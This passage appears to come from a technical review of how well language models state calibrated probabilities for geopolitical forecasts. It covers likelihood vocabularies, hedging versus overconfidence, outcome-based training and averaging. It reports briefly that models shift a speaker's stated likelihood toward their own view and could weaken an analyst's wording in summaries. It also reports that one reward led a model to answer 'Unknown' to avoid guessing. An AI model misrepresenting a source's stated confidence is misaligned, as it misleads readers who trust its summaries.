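Petridis and colleagues also gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. A model that always answered 50 would miss the original number by 25 points on average.

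| | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier but sometimes introduced new mistakes. One small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

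The prompts in these tests didn't define the words, so the tests measure the meanings models use by default. Strong models use the words consistently enough that supplying a scale seems reasonable. For small models, it is safer to start with a number and look up the matching word, provided the number is informative.

### When a model disagrees with the speaker

Models also interpret other people's forecasts, for example when they summarize an analyst's report, and a model's own estimate of the probability can distort its interpretation. Belem and colleagues gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Nobody could know whether such statements were true. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average individual did.

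The researchers then used statements that are plainly true or false, such as ones naming the capital of Peru. The speaker used the same likelihood words in both cases, so the models' answers should have been the same. But when the statement was false, the six best models estimated the speaker's probability as 7 points lower on average. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The pattern held for nine of the ten models on 400 more statements about science.

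Belem and colleagues also show the effect in ordinary writing. They asked ChatGPT for headlines about two studies, each of which called its finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" in the headline about human-caused climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" in the one about vaccines and autism.

The bias that produced the second headline would distort an intelligence summary, though a reader may welcome that headline. If an analyst writes that a ceasefire is "likely" and the model rates it as less probable, the model may weaken the word in its summary without noting the change. A fixed scale makes this easier to catch, because a program can check that each official term in the source reappears unchanged in the summary. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and the August 2026 test can't show whether newer models have the same bias, because it used words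 without statements.

### Agency rules for AI-drafted analysis

Directive 203 applies to all analytic products of the US intelligence agencies, so its scale also covers products drafted with AI. Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow the standards in Directive 203. Staff remain accountable for the analysis and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's recommendations. With some exceptions for security, agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.

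Federal News Network describes separate US standards for how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated material, but they don't deal with likelihood. The British guidance on the Yardstick doesn't mention AI.

The policy section of Directive 505 requires regular audits of AI performance, but it doesn't require agencies to check whether the events a model calls "likely" happen 55% to 80% of the time. An agency could add that check to its audits if it recorded the date, the numerical probability and the outcome for each likelihood word the model used.

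## Whether models are too cautious or too confident about world events

Sharpening, or moving probabilities away from 50%, helps a model that is too cautious and harms one that is overconfident, so an analyst has to know which way a model errs before correcting it. Two reports published about a month apart in late 2025 came to opposite conclusions about which way models err.

### Hedging at Bridgewater, overconfidence on Kalshi

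*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. For each question, ten copies of a language model search the news independently, choosing each search based on the last one's results, and each gives a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to settle them. It replaces the average forecast only if it has high confidence in its revision. The last step is Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81%.

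The Bridgewater team says the system needs sharpening because language models hedge towards 50%. In their example, a model gives 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. They add that even when an outcome is certain, models often say 95% in case something unexpected happens. Rewording the prompt did little to reduce this hedging, but sharpening improved the system's Brier score in a backtest.

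In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) found the opposite. All five models tested were overconfident, with expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.120 to 0.395. Nel, of the company Lotus AI, built the test, KalshiBench, from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models answered 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. They had no access to news, each gave one answer per question, and the prompt told them to be calibrated.

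Both reports suggest that the cause is training on people's ratings of answers. The Bridgewater team thinks this training makes models hedge, while Nel thinks it rewards them for sounding confident. Neither report tests its explanation.

### One number, two readings

Part of the clash comes from how KalshiBench scored answers. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that is 80% sure of "no" should write 20, but many wrote 80, which the scoring counted as an 80% forecast that the event would happen. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once.

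The paper's own tables support this. GPT-5.2's "accuracy" across the confidence levels adds up to 121 questions, the number of events that happened, but the model answered 196 correctly. One table shows the model right 34% of the time when the number it gave was above 90, while another shows it wrong only 28% of the time.

The last two columns below avoid the problem because they use the model's confidence in whichever answer it thought likelier.

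| | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |

The models were still overconfident, by between 4.5 and 16 percentage points on average. The evidence is clearest at the low end of the scale, where the mix-up matters least. Qwen gave 73 events an average probability of 4%, and 26 of them happened. Claude gave 36 events an average probability of 5%, and seven happened. If Claude's forecasts had been calibrated and the events independent, seven or more would have happened only about once in 300 such tests. Sharpening would cut those 5% forecasts to below 1% and make them worse.

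However, the reported ECEs of the other four models are not reliable. Two of the paper's main findings are also unreliable: that only Claude beat a constant forecast, and that extended reasoning harms calibration. The second finding depends on GPT-5.2's score.

The same mix-up seems to affect *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025), a smaller study from the research group Lossfunk. It tested four models on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 of them on geopolitics. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. It could not have scored that badly if it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%. The squared error would then be at most 0.25 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the worst possible average is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

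Later papers also base assumptions on these scores. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompted forecasts as "often overconfident" and cites three studies in support, including KalshiBench.

### What news search changes

KalshiBench's models answered from memory, while Bridgewater's system searches the news. The Bridgewater team also ran its system without search, and the difference in Brier scores shows how much search matters. None of these runs had access to market prices.

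| | Without search | With search | Market price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench backtest, 498 questions | 0.123 | 0.114 | – |
| Its 76 prediction-market questions | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Live markets that closed in August 2025, 64 questions | 0.361 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The live score of 0.361 without search is hard to square with a general habit of hedging, since saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Suppose each forecast's distance from 50% is multiplied by k. The Brier score is then

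0.25 − kM + k²D

Here D is the average squared distance from 50%, and M is the average distance towards the actual outcome, counted as negative when the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. With k = 1 the score was above 0.25, so D must be larger than M. The best k is M/(2D), so it is less than a half. The system without news would have scored better by moving every forecast more than halfway back to 50%.

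Stale knowledge probably explains much of this. The best off-the-shelf model in the report was OpenAI's o3, whose training data ended in May 2024. The backtest began with questions from July 2024, but the live markets came more than a year after the cut-off. The live sample may also have contained more surprises than usual, because the 64 markets were the ones that closed within days. A market on whether something will happen by a certain date closes early only if it happens.

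Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, provides other evidence that informed models are cautious. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given both news and market prices usually stated less extreme probabilities than the market. However, the comparison covers only outcomes that happened, for which a higher probability always looks better, so it doesn't show that the models were too cautious overall.

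News can also mislead models. One model in Karkar and Chopra's study was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It first answered "no" with 85% confidence. After it was given headlines that such tariffs were likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence, which was wrong. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) found that news also raised models' forecasts on questions about Russia capturing territory. Models without news put the chances 2.0 points above the prices on Polymarket, another prediction market. With English-language news, the gap was 3.4 points. The prices were themselves 3.5 points too high on average.

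### Averages, rare events and newer models

Bridgewater measured the benefit of sharpening on averages of ten forecasts, whereas KalshiBench scored single answers. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle whenever the runs disagree, so an average can be too cautious even if no single answer is. In football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the probabilities of seven model versions and found no consistent bias towards caution or overconfidence.

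The share of questions that resolve "no" also affects whether a model looks too cautious or too confident. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", or about 5%. A model that gave each capture a 15% chance would overestimate the risk of capture, but it would also be too cautious about answering "no", because it would be 85% sure of an answer that was right about 95% of the time. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.73 would correct this almost perfectly, turning 15% into about 5%. The same correction would make the KalshiBench models' forecasts worse, because far more than 5% of the events they gave a 5% chance happened.

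Both reports can be right about their own set-ups. An average of several well-informed forecasts may need to be moved away from 50%, while a single forecast from memory may need to be moved toward it. Access to news doesn't by itself determine which correction a model needs, since the Eternis 8B model was still overconfident above 50% even though most of its prompts included articles.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), the largest recent test, also withheld news, but its results look better than KalshiBench's. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with a baseline of 0.216 for always stating the share of events that happened. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, no clear improvement on the baseline, and the 7B version scored worse than the baseline.

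For Claude Opus, the Murphy decomposition is

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

The first term, calibration error, implies a typical gap of about 11 points between stated probability and observed frequency. Correcting this error perfectly would lower the score only to 0.181, so poor discrimination is the bigger weakness. The study doesn't report whether the probabilities were too extreme or too moderate. It suggests that the models all tended to hedge, because their errors were strongly correlated, but the errors would also be correlated if the models gave high probabilities to the same wrong outcomes.

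Newer models were not clearly better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, although about 480 of its roughly 1,150 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before its training data ended.

### Standings in 2026

Complete forecasting systems have improved much more. ForecastBench, the source of Bridgewater's backtest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems could no longer be distinguished statistically from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions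 from prediction platforms.

The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared bots with professional forecasters more directly in a tournament in the first months of 2026. A team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 tournament, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

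These scores measure accuracy and don't show whether the remaining errors come from caution or overconfidence. Given these scores, though, severe miscalibration is unlikely in the best systems. A system's builder can influence how cautious it is. Metaculus, for instance, tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

A system can also look well calibrated on market questions by copying the market price, which won't help an analyst whose question has no market. ForecastBench supplies current prices with its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, after Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

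### Geopolitics and an unfolding war

Few tests report geopolitics separately, and those that do have little data. In Karkar and Chopra's study, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lower ECEs on geopolitics (0.09 and 0.12) than on any other topic. Adding news raised all four models' ECEs on geopolitics, with GPT-5's rising to 0.16. But each figure comes from 25 questions. If 25 perfectly calibrated forecasts fell into five equal groups at 30% or 70%, their ECE would average about 0.17 by chance.

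The Polymarket study included 34 recent geopolitical questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them (lower is better), while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.229, barely better than always saying 50%. A newer model would be expected to do better, so such a large gap in the other direction is a reason not to rely on either score.

The most detailed test followed the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) posed 42 questions about 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Five models read news articles meant to predate each moment, analysed the situation and stated a probability. The researchers marked an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later.

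The reported "calibration consistency" score, defined as 1 minus the average distance between forecast and outcome, was 0.72. Economic questions scored 0.79, while questions about political signals and about the war spreading scored 0.67. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards extreme forecasts because the distances aren't squared. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 but would have scored 0.76 if it had rounded every forecast to 0% or 100%.

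The paper's scores for individual questions allow a better check. The table shows each model's average confidence in the outcome it rated more likely, and how often that outcome occurred. A 50% forecast counts as half right.

| | Confidence | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 76% | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78% | 87% | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 81% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83% | 83% | 0.12 |
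| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |

None of the five models looks overconfident on average, and two look slightly cautious, though with only 42 questions, a gap of five to nine points could easily be due to chance. A model with a good average can also make confident mistakes. Gemini gave a 95% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which had not happened by the cut-off.

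Later news also seems to have reached the models, which would make all of these figures look better than they should. When asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, Claude put the chance at 95%. Its answer mentioned Iranian missile attacks that had already hit US bases, and a new supreme leader whose appointment the paper dates to 3 March. One possible explanation is that news sites update published articles without changing the original date.

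### Leaks, question choice and shared outcomes

Even when a question is about events after the training cut-off, the information supplied with it can leak the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. Paleka and colleagues (2025) also warn of logical leakage, where the choice of questions gives away the answer. For example, suppose a backtest in 2026 includes the question "Will A and B sign a ceasefire by 2030?" because it has already been resolved. The answer must be yes, since "no" would not be known until 2030.

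Bridgewater checked its own backtest for leaks more carefully than most. A language model flagged suspicious search results, and the team estimated that 1.65% of all results revealed later information. Removing the flagged results only changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, when people checked 502 results by hand, they found 25 leaks, nine of which the model had missed. The live test can't leak in this way, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the test compared the system with market prices on only 64 questions and did not compare it with superforecasters.

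Market questions also differ from those analysts face. In KalshiBench, 83 of the 300 questions were about sport and six were about world affairs. Market questions tend to concern events with a firm deadline and an undisputed result, whereas a minister may ask whether a government is losing control of its army. The war study's questions were closer to that kind, and its researchers acknowledge that some concern matters of degree, or events that may not have happened yet.

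Its 42 questions also all depend on one war. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, they would provide only about as much evidence as eight independent questions. The 65 territorial markets also all concern one war, and a single Russian breakthrough could have resolved several of them "yes" at once.

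## Whether training for calibration carries over to forecasts

Trivia and mathematics questions are easier to train on than forecasts because they are plentiful and a program can mark the answers at once. Training on forecasts requires thousands of events with known outcomes. If calibration is a general skill, training a model on trivia and mathematics should also make its forecasts better calibrated. For example, a model that has learned to lower its confidence when it knows little about a capital city should do the same when it knows little about a ceasefire.

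The opposing view is that a model has to learn from the outcomes of real events. Mathematics problems can teach it to doubt answers that change from one attempt to the next, but an event can be uncertain even when the model gives the same forecast every time. For example, the model needs to learn how often governments miss the deadlines they announce, which quiz questions don't teach.

### From news questions to exam questions

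The main evidence for a general skill comes from a model trained on forecasts and tested on exams. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight, their set of 52,183 free-answer questions about the news, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. They call the result OpenForecaster 8B. Language models wrote the news questions:

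1. DeepSeek-v3 reads a news article and writes up to three questions that the article answers, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.
2. Llama 4 Maverick rejects questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, about 60% of them, and keeps the best one from each article.
3. The same model rewrites any wording that gives the answer away. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer itself. Rewriting or rejection dealt with about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.
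4. A last filter drops numerical answers and events from before 2024.

The forecaster also sees up to five excerpts from an offline news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolves. When the researchers trained the model on 30,000 questions without removing leaked answers, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on 302 later questions from other news outlets. Its calibration also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions).

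This is evidence of transfer, but the model may have learned only to state lower probabilities. Qwen3-8B starts out very overconfident on general questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.469 in the CalibSFT experiments, so training that lowered all its probabilities would improve its calibration on almost any hard exam. The researchers would need to report AUROC before and after training to show that the model had become better at telling which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Training on forecasts doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts either. Sarfati and colleagues found that the Eternis 8B model, which its developers had also trained on OpenForesight, was overconfident when it gave probabilities above 50%.

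### Why the model answered "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. Rewarding only correct answers led to poor calibration, with a worse score than stating 0% every time. With the RLCR reward, which they call the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases.

The arithmetic explains why. An honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average under RLCR. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025, which is hardly more than the zero for "Unknown" at 0%. On hard questions the model has almost no reason to try. The researchers' remedy was to add one point for a correct answer, so that the expected reward becomes

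p + p²

The 5% guess now earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The extra point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting the probability it believes. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score. RLCR had been tested on questions with known answers, where a model more often has a reasonable guess. A reward that works on those questions can evidently need changing for forecasts.

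### A skill that didn't cross between question formats

Another experiment is some evidence against the view that calibration is a general skill. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-answer questions, another on 20,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, and a third on 10,000 of each. Their Brier score for free answers is the RLCR reward, so higher is better, and answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores zero.

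| Training questions | Free-answer Brier score | Yes/no forecasts on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
| Free-answer only | 0.086 | no improvement |
| Yes/no only | 0.004 | improved |
| Half of each | 0.065 | improved |

Training on free-answer questions alone did not improve yes/no forecasts, and yes/no training barely improved free answers. If training a model to name the next prime minister doesn't help it judge whether a ceasefire will happen, training it on trivia seems unlikely to help more. The comparison is flawed, though, because the Manifold questions went back five years. Qwen may have already known many of the outcomes, which would make the questions poor training for either format.

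### Training on resolved events

The more direct approach is to train the model on the kind of question it will face. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes/no questions from news articles, gave Qwen3-32B only articles published before the forecast date, and had a separate model look up what happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability Qwen gave to the actual outcome. The 5,120 training forecasts were dated July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later.

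| | Metaculus, 293 questions: ECE | Brier score | Generated, 500 questions: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.173 | 0.243 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.229 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.191 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.060 | 0.198 |

Training halved the calibration error on Metaculus questions, from 0.218 to 0.104, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. People wrote the Metaculus questions, so the gain carried over from machine-written questions to human-written ones. The Brier score fell by 0.068, which seems too much to come from calibration alone. If the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies were about equal across the scale, better calibration would lower the score by 0.037, roughly half of that drop.

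An earlier study with the same lead author, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), compared two 14-billion-parameter models trained on real outcomes with control copies trained on randomized outcomes. On 2,300 questions, the models trained on real outcomes had significantly better Brier scores than both the control copies and the untrained originals. The improvement therefore came from the real outcomes rather than from practice at writing forecasts.

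### Five scoring rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of proper scoring rule matters in practice, although in theory it shouldn't, because all such rules reward honesty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days, changing only the reward. One sample question, with a forecast date of 3 December 2025, asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The prompt contains ten summaries of news articles from the previous two weeks.

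The rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the model gives an event a 10% probability and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is 2.30 and the Brier penalty is 0.81. If the model gave it 1%, the logarithmic penalty doubles to 4.61, while the Brier penalty rises only to 0.98. Of the two rules from the beta family, Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The results below are for 965 held-out questions.

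| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

The logarithmic reward gave the best calibration, but the differences between the leading rewards are small compared with the random variation between training runs. Three models trained with the logarithmic reward had ECEs from 0.031 to 0.063, and three trained with the Brier reward had ECEs from 0.059 to 0.073. Average AUROC was the same for both rewards.

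A low ECE is also easier to achieve here than it looks. Only 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, so a model that always answered "27%" would have an ECE of 0.015, lower than that of any model in the table. Its Brier score would be 0.204, worse than the untrained model's, so the trained models did learn more than that. But in the study's own statistical breakdown, about three fifths of the improvement under either main reward comes from removing a systematic bias in the forecasts. A recalibration map might remove much of this bias without any training, but neither this study nor *Future-as-Label* tried one on the untrained model.

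Most of the researchers on these two studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. The company has released the model and training data from *Future-as-Label*, so outsiders can check that result.

### AlphaBet, and a way for outcome training to backfire

Independent support comes from *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and then forecast. The model forecast each event on several dates and received a separate reward for each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on events from March to May 2026. Many questions have several options, so the Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all the options and can reach 2.

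| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 0.497 |

When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Articles chosen by the trained version improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from how the trained version turned evidence into probabilities. More than half of the 0.06 advantage remained when neither version had any articles, which again suggests that training had corrected a general bias.

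OpenForecaster's method scored slightly worse than the untrained model on Forecast-Dojo. This is limited evidence of another failure to transfer, because the rerun was a harsh test. It left out the yes/no questions that Chandak and colleagues had found necessary. The method also produces a single answer with a probability, and the scoring spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, which averaged about seven.

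AlphaBet also revealed a trap in the training algorithm. Many of these projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This sounds harmless, but it changes the probability that the model learns to state. If outcome k has probability qₖ and the scores have standard deviation σₖ when k happens, training pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to

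qₖ / σₖ

Suppose a ceasefire has a 20% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 10% and half are 30%. If the ceasefire happens, their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of its penalties gives 0.2/0.16 = 1.25 for a ceasefire and 0.8/0.04 = 20 for no ceasefire, so training pushes the model towards a forecast of 1.25/21.25, or about 6%.

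Ye and colleagues tested this by training models with and without the division. With the logarithmic reward, the Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse, even though it used real outcomes and a proper score. Accuracy hardly differed, so almost all of the harm was to calibration. Chandak and colleagues and both Lightning Rod studies omit the division.

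The flaw complicates the best-known failure of outcome training. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen models on resolved questions, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes. He tested the explanation on school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75, replacing each answer with 0 or 100 at random, so that an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100. After 512 examples, a model trained on these random replacements got about 65% of the original answers right, compared with 75% for one trained on the true answers and 67.5% for one rewarded only for its format.

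Levy then used Polymarket prices as the training target, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A model can therefore learn to imitate a market, but Levy didn't check those forecasts against outcomes. In October 2026, he added a note saying that he regretted using the division in his experiments and that it weakens the outcome-based results. The division doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50%, because in AlphaBet it made forecasts too extreme. Having too few examples may be a better explanation, since *Future-as-Label* succeeded with ten times as many as the coin-flip experiment used.

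### The missing test

The most direct evidence on this dispute would come from training a model's confidence on trivia or mathematics and testing it on forecasts. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. The closest evidence is on transfer between subjects with known answers, and it is mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics and improved their calibration on GPQA and on trivia, but it treats SimpleQA as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation. RLCR's benefits shrank outside its training task. Kale found no stable transfer of internal confidence signals between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

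*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on test questions from the same datasets, but the signals behind the trained confidence depended on how closely a question resembled the training data. A model may therefore learn something specific to arithmetic problems that could be mistaken for general self-knowledge unless the model is also tested on other subjects.

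A decisive experiment would start with one model and make four versions:

- one trained on trivia and mathematics with a calibration reward
- one trained on the same number of resolved events
- one trained on those events with the outcomes shuffled
- one left untrained, with Platt scaling fitted to a few hundred past forecasts

All four would then forecast the same later events from the same articles. The quiz training should include yes/no questions, since skill at one question format may not carry over to another. The share of test events that happen should also differ from the share in training, so that a model can't do well just by learning the base rate. Judging by the error margins in the scoring-rule study, about 1,000 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 in the Brier score, provided that they don't all depend on a few crises.

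If the quiz-trained version came close to the event-trained one in both calibration and AUROC, calibration would look like a general skill. If only the event-trained version improved, developers would need to train on real outcomes. If Platt scaling did as well as either, the training would have added little beyond a correction for bias.

### Geopolitics, long horizons and rare events

Studies of training on real events report results averaged over many subjects. The scoring-rule study pools geopolitics with politics, economics, business, science and sport, so better forecasts of company announcements could hide worse forecasts of wars. Xu and colleagues add that OpenForecaster has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

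Forecast horizons are mostly short: days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*, up to 90 days in the scoring-rule study, and a median of six days in AlphaBet's main test. AlphaBet gives some reason for optimism about longer horizons. Training on several dates instead of one improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days before an event closed and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before, though two weeks is still a short time in diplomacy.

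For questions that resolve as late as 2028, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. In their detailed results, training reduced consistency violations by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, well below the 44% and 19% quoted in the paper's main text. But violations of one basic rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, rose by 46% and 37%, and a model that breaks this rule can't be calibrated on both versions of the question.

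A model's knowledge also becomes outdated. OpenForecaster's accuracy and Brier score worsened from May to August 2025, although it always had news up to a month before each event. A possible remedy, described in *FutureWorld* (2026), is to keep training as events resolve. Its agents trained on real outcomes for eight consecutive days and got better at predicting the answers to a fixed set of 500 questions. Eight days is too short to show whether such a model would stay calibrated through a change of government.

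Calibration on rare events is the hardest to assess, because more than a quarter of the events in the scoring-rule study happened. ECE with ten equal-width bins also groups all forecasts below 10% together. If a model gives coups a 1% chance and they happen 5% of the time, it understates the risk fivefold, but the gap is only four percentage points. Training with Beta(2,8), the scoring rule that emphasizes low probabilities, produced no better overall calibration than training with the logarithmic score.

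A model's average score can also improve while its large errors become more common. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, the DeepSeek model's average Brier score improved after training, but the share of questions on which it scored above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. On a yes/no question, a score above 0.5 means the model gave more than 70% probability to the wrong outcome.

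## Whether averaging several forecasts improves calibration

Averaging forecasts requires no training and no record of past outcomes. A developer asks one model for the same forecast several times, or asks several models once each, and reports the mean. This usually improves the Brier score, but calibration can stay the same or get worse.

### What the mean guarantees

Suppose two runs of a model give a ceasefire 60% and 80%, so their mean is 70%.

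| Squared error | Ceasefire | No ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| 60% forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% forecast | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two errors | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean forecast, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The mean forecast does better than the average of the two errors by 0.01, whatever happens. That gain equals the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, 0.1² = 0.01. The general identity dates from 1994, and Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply it to language models. For forecasts pᵢ with mean m and an outcome y of 0 or 1,

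(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term can't be negative, so the mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. It can still be worse than the best individual score. If the ceasefire happens, the 80% forecast scores 0.04 and the mean scores 0.09.

Unlike the mean, the median can have a worse (higher) Brier score than the individual runs have on average. If four runs give 20% and three give 90%, the median is 20% and the mean is 50%. If the event happens, the median scores 0.64, while the seven runs score 0.37 on average and the mean scores 0.25.

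Averaging also can't remove an error that every forecast shares. Suppose a ceasefire has a 50% chance, a model leans 10 points too high, and each run adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected Brier score of the mean of n runs is

0.25 + 0.1² + 0.1²/n

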